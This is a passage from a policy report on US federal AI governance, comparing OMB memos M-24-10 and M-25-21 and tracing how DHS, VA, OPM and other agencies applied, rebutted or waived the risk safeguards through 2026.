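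The five extensions covered a translation app, two tools that search social media, a body scanner, and software that picks out faces in video evidence. Hysen said DHS needed more information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. The extension for the translation app, which is similar to the Mercatus example, allowed border officers to keep using it.

The clearest evidence that the deadline had an effect comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which uses a tool called Hurricane Score to estimate how likely a person released from detention under electronic monitoring is to stop complying. Hysen classed the tool as rights-impacting, so ICE had to meet the required practices or shut it down. The review found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. DHS then compared scores with what people had done, and Hysen reported that accuracy did not vary meaningfully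 by age, gender or nation of origin. The added testing was an improvement, although Hysen gave no figures and did not mention a test by race.

Hysen also decided that 27 uses on OMB's presumed lists did not meet the definitions. One was the AI that detects people from surveillance towers along the border. Hysen reasoned that an agent reviews each alert before anyone acts, so the AI is not a principal basis for a decision. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Hurricane Score, which Hysen counted as rights-impacting although it was only one of many factors that officers considered. Hysen still told the border agency to apply the safeguards to the towers by February 2025. The memo did not cover a separate tool that recommends whether to detain people, because the tool follows rules written by humans and so did not count as AI.

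Early in 2025, Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* praised the longer inventory but criticised these decisions. It argued that the towers are meant to start a chain of events that ends in people being detained, and that human review is a weak safeguard because people tend to defer to computers. It also found that Customs and Border Protection had given the same answer about risks for every regulated use without an extension, saying the details might be sensitive. The ACLU had warned about this exception on the day of the announcement.

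DHS retired one planned use shortly after 1 December, but Hysen did not say why. DHS also intended to drop one of the social media tools in 2025 for budget reasons. Neither case is good evidence that an agency stopped using a system because it had failed the safeguards.

### The companion memo on buying AI

M-24-18, OMB's September 2024 memorandum on buying AI, could have reduced problems like the missing vendor information at DHS. Givens had called purchasing the "inflection point", since an agency can insist on testing before it spends any money. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Statement on Vice President Harris’ announcement on the OMB Policy* had also predicted that the government's demands on its vendors would influence private companies' standards. OMB replaced M-24-18 in April 2025, as PYMNTS's *White House Gives Federal Agencies Greater Flexibility in Adopting AI* reported, so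 the memorandum had little time to reduce such problems or influence private standards.

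## How the Trump administration replaced the memo, and what agencies have done since

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order behind M-24-10, through Executive Order 14148, according to GAO. The memo stayed in force because the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under Biden's order. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-10. OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025. OMB released a companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, at the same time.

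### The administration's case

Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official, said the new memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and make agencies more efficient. Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, said in the same White House announcement that agencies were falling behind on AI largely because of bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House promised that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. MeriTalk quoted the fact sheet as saying that chief AI officers were to become "change agents and AI advocates".

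Agencies' accounts support this only in part. In their autumn 2025 compliance plans, they mostly blamed poor data, weak IT infrastructure, and shortages of skills and money, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. They had said much the same in 2024. Some also complained about approvals. The Energy Department said its staff could not get the latest AI tools because the tools were awaiting clearance under FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, and the Transportation Department said security and compliance processes created "friction". But those delays came from security rules that predate M-24-10, and replacing the memo did not remove them.

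### How the two memos differ

The replacement kept much of M-24-10's structure. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory and a compliance plan, and the large departments must still have a governance board. The exemptions for national security systems and most research remain, as does the central rule that an agency must stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices.

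The new memo replaces M-24-10's two regulated categories with one, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on areas including civil rights, privacy, access to services such as housing and credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets. The new list drops the environment, which M-24-10 had listed separately.

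| Matter | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practices | 15, six of them only for rights-impacting AI | 7 |
| When agencies must presume that AI is covered | It controls or significantly influences a listed activity | It is a principal basis for a decision or action in a listed area |
| Who may rebut the presumption | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
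| Testing for disparities between groups | Required before and during use | No specific requirement |
| Telling people about an adverse decision | Required | No requirement |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Repeat review of risks | At least yearly | Periodic |
| Pilots on the public | Covered | Exempt, with conditions |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | None |
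| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The presumption now applies only if the tool is already a principal basis for a listed decision, so a significant influence is no longer enough. This change may matter more than it looks, because an agency that thinks its tool merely informs an official could conclude that the presumption doesn't apply. OMB limited that argument somewhat by adding that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

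OMB also gets less information about the determinations agencies make to rebut the presumption. Chief AI officers used to report each one to OMB within 30 days. The main text of M-25-21 requires reports only "upon request", but the table at the end of the memo lists them as yearly. OMB's instructions for the 2025 inventory did not resolve this inconsistency, since they explained how to report and publish waivers but not determinations. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination.

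The current rules still address discrimination. The impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups and any steps the agency plans against harms such as unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor for effects that may break civil rights law. But under these rules an agency could test a fraud-detection model for overall accuracy without comparing its error rates for different racial groups. M-24-10 required that comparison and also covered harmful bias that was not illegal.

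M-25-21 keeps the right to human review and appeal "when appropriate", but that right is probably less useful without the duty to tell people about adverse decisions. Other laws often require an agency to send a letter when it refuses someone a benefit, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to mention that AI played a part. People who don't know AI was involved are unlikely to challenge its mistakes.

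The exemption for pilots is new. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", and the chief AI officer must certify and track it. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum size or length, so an agency could in principle test a high-impact tool on real applicants for months before finishing an impact assessment.

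OMB also cut the list of presumed uses. The following were in M-24-10 but have no entry of their own in M-25-21:

- protecting elections and voting infrastructure
- copying a person's likeness or voice without consent
- inferring people's emotions or whether they are lying
- detecting cheating by students, influencing admissions and other uses in education
- adoption, child protection and custody
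- controlling industrial emissions

A use on this list can still be high-impact if it meets the general definition, but agencies no longer presume that it does. The Trump administration kept most of the entries on policing and immigration, including facial recognition, crime forecasting and risk assessments of asylum seekers.

### Continuity or weaker protection

Analysts have read these changes differently. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity "more striking than the change" and argued that agencies' investments in AI governance would keep their value. Some specialists were relieved. In *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, one said there was "more overlap than I expected", and another thought a single category would be easier for agencies to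 apply.

Langevin (2026) was more worried. *Who Governs Government AI?*, published in March 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that M-25-21 leaves agencies to build so much of their own process that protection will depend on their staff and budgets. The Labor Department, for example, had its own impact assessment form, while a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still writing its procedure for waivers. About 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025. Many of the AI specialists hired under Biden were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss.

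Both accounts contain errors about the memos. Langevin described the grounds for waivers as broader than before, but both memos give the same two: that compliance would increase overall risk, or that it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Under either memo, only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver. Brookings treated the publication of waivers as new, though M-24-10 already required it. It also dated the new memos 15 April 2025 and put the compliance deadline a year later. The correct deadline is 3 April 2026, 365 days after OMB issued M-25-21, which OMB confirmed in its inventory instructions.

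Brookings is right about the offices and paperwork, nearly all of which survived. Langevin's reading fits the text better on what individuals can expect from an agency, because most of what OMB removed protected people affected by agency decisions.

Neither analysis emphasized that the new deadline fell 16 months after the old one. OMB's extensions for 206 uses would have expired by 1 December 2025. Replacing M-24-10 gave agencies four more months to bring even those uses into compliance.

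### Purchasing and later changes

M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's memo on buying AI, for solicitations issued after 1 October 2025. Agencies must work out at the start of a purchase whether it involves high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. OMB also urged agencies to buy American AI.

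Brookings pointed out that a memo to agencies cannot bind vendors until its terms are in contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, later wrote AI-specific buying rules that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA made some changes industry groups had requested.

As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21, but it has added a separate memo on political bias in language models, following Trump's July 2025 order against "woke" AI. In that memo, OMB told agencies to review existing contracts and update their policies by 11 March 2026, according to Government Executive (2025).

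On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "superintelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) noted that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so the memo's scope should be the same. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still saying "AI" in December.

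### The 2025 compliance plans and inventory

Agencies were slower to publish their plans than they had been under Biden. The new plans were due by 30 September 2025, and FedScoop found about 20 of them. All 24 CFO Act agencies had published plans in 2024, but for nine of them FedScoop could find neither a new plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time. A government shutdown that began the day after the deadline probably explains some of the gap, and more plans appeared in October.

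The shutdown also delayed the 2025 inventory, which agencies had to post by 28 January 2026. Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses in OMB's combined list as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs (VA), according to Government Executive. Health and Human Services again listed the most uses of any agency, 447, but classed very few as high-impact.

The new list has 69% more uses than the final 2024 count of 2,133. Government Executive reported growth of 105% because it compared the new list with the incomplete count from December 2024. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for over a quarter of the total increase. It told FedScoop that the jump came mainly from including research and development projects it had not previously reported.

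But OMB let agencies report 20 common kinds of use collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, if the use was not high-impact. The total of 3,611 therefore leaves out a lot of everyday chatbot use. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of CFO Act agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

The share of uses subject to the minimum practices fell from about 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. NASA's research projects account for part of the fall. Another part may come from agencies deciding that uses presumed to be high-impact were not. They listed 110 such uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Counting those would bring the share to about 15%, though agencies had also rebutted the presumption under M-24-10, including 27 times at Homeland Security.

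Many of the agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called that test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on M-24-10, said it was often hard to tell whether AI was the principal basis, and that asking whether it played any part in the decision would be much easier. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to M-24-10.

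Some entries also contained less information for the public. Friedler noted that VA had explained in 2024 how it was protecting veterans from risky uses, and that much of this detail was missing in 2025. OMB asked nine questions about risk management, most of them multiple choice, and only for high-impact uses already in full operation.

### The April 2026 deadline

Just after the 3 April 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

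VA had the most work to do and seems to have done most of it. It answered all nine questions for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four others or moved them back to development, which temporarily took them out of the rules. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. This is better evidence than anything from 2024 that the rule made agencies stop using some AI tools, although Labor did not say which uses it had stopped. Its new inventory listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

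At other agencies, the statements and inventories did not always match. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as still in development. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. GSA did not sort its uses by risk, so its statement that it had not needed to stop any is hard to assess.

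Some agencies instead reclassified high-impact uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with its two high-impact uses in operation, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agencies made them around the time the safeguards were due, and the inventories contain little that outsiders could use to check them.

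Waivers were rare. The only one FedScoop described was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Agencies have little reason to seek waivers when they can decide that a use is not high-impact.

The most serious gap was in law enforcement. Justice and Homeland Security, which had the most high-impact uses after VA, had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop reported. Neither had Commerce, Transportation, or Health and Human Services. Homeland Security was then more than 50 days into a partial shutdown. Its high-impact uses included Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. In December 2024, the department had published a fuller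 account than any other agency. M-25-21, like M-24-10, set no penalty for missing the deadline.

### Hiring, Homeland Security and human review

On 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, took the "principal basis" argument further. In a memo, it advised department heads that AI is generally not high-impact when used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring data, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

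OPM reasoned that an official's own judgement becomes the basis for a decision if the official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work. It added that human oversight alone would not be enough. OPM's chief information officer said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected most to the advice on evaluating applicants, since an AI summary or recommendation can weigh heavily in who gets the job. OPM's argument is strongest when an official reads a few applications in full alongside the AI's notes, and much weaker when the AI ranks 500 applicants and the official reads the top 20. The ranking then effectively decides the outcome for the other 480, whose applications nobody has independently reviewed.

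Homeland Security loosened its rules the following month. Its revised AI directive, which took effect in September and became public in October, lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026). He pointed out that the officer could grant waivers without an outside check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff and without telling Congress or the public, and that a waiver need never expire.

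The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer should not be able to use one to avoid M-25-21's requirements. But M-25-21 doesn't ban mass surveillance, and its reporting rules for waivers cover only the minimum practices, so a waiver of the department's own ban could probably stay secret. This matters in practice because in September Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency told FedScoop that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

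OPM's advice depends on officials having time to review what the AI produces, which they may not have at some agencies. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said at an event on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed at the same event and wanted humans to stay involved.

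Rojas was talking mainly about IT and network security, and did not say that the department had dropped human review of decisions about farmers or food benefits. M-25-21 would still require suitable human oversight if AI were a principal basis for those decisions. But if the department classed the AI as merely assisting an official, the requirement would not apply, and the official might have little time to check its work.
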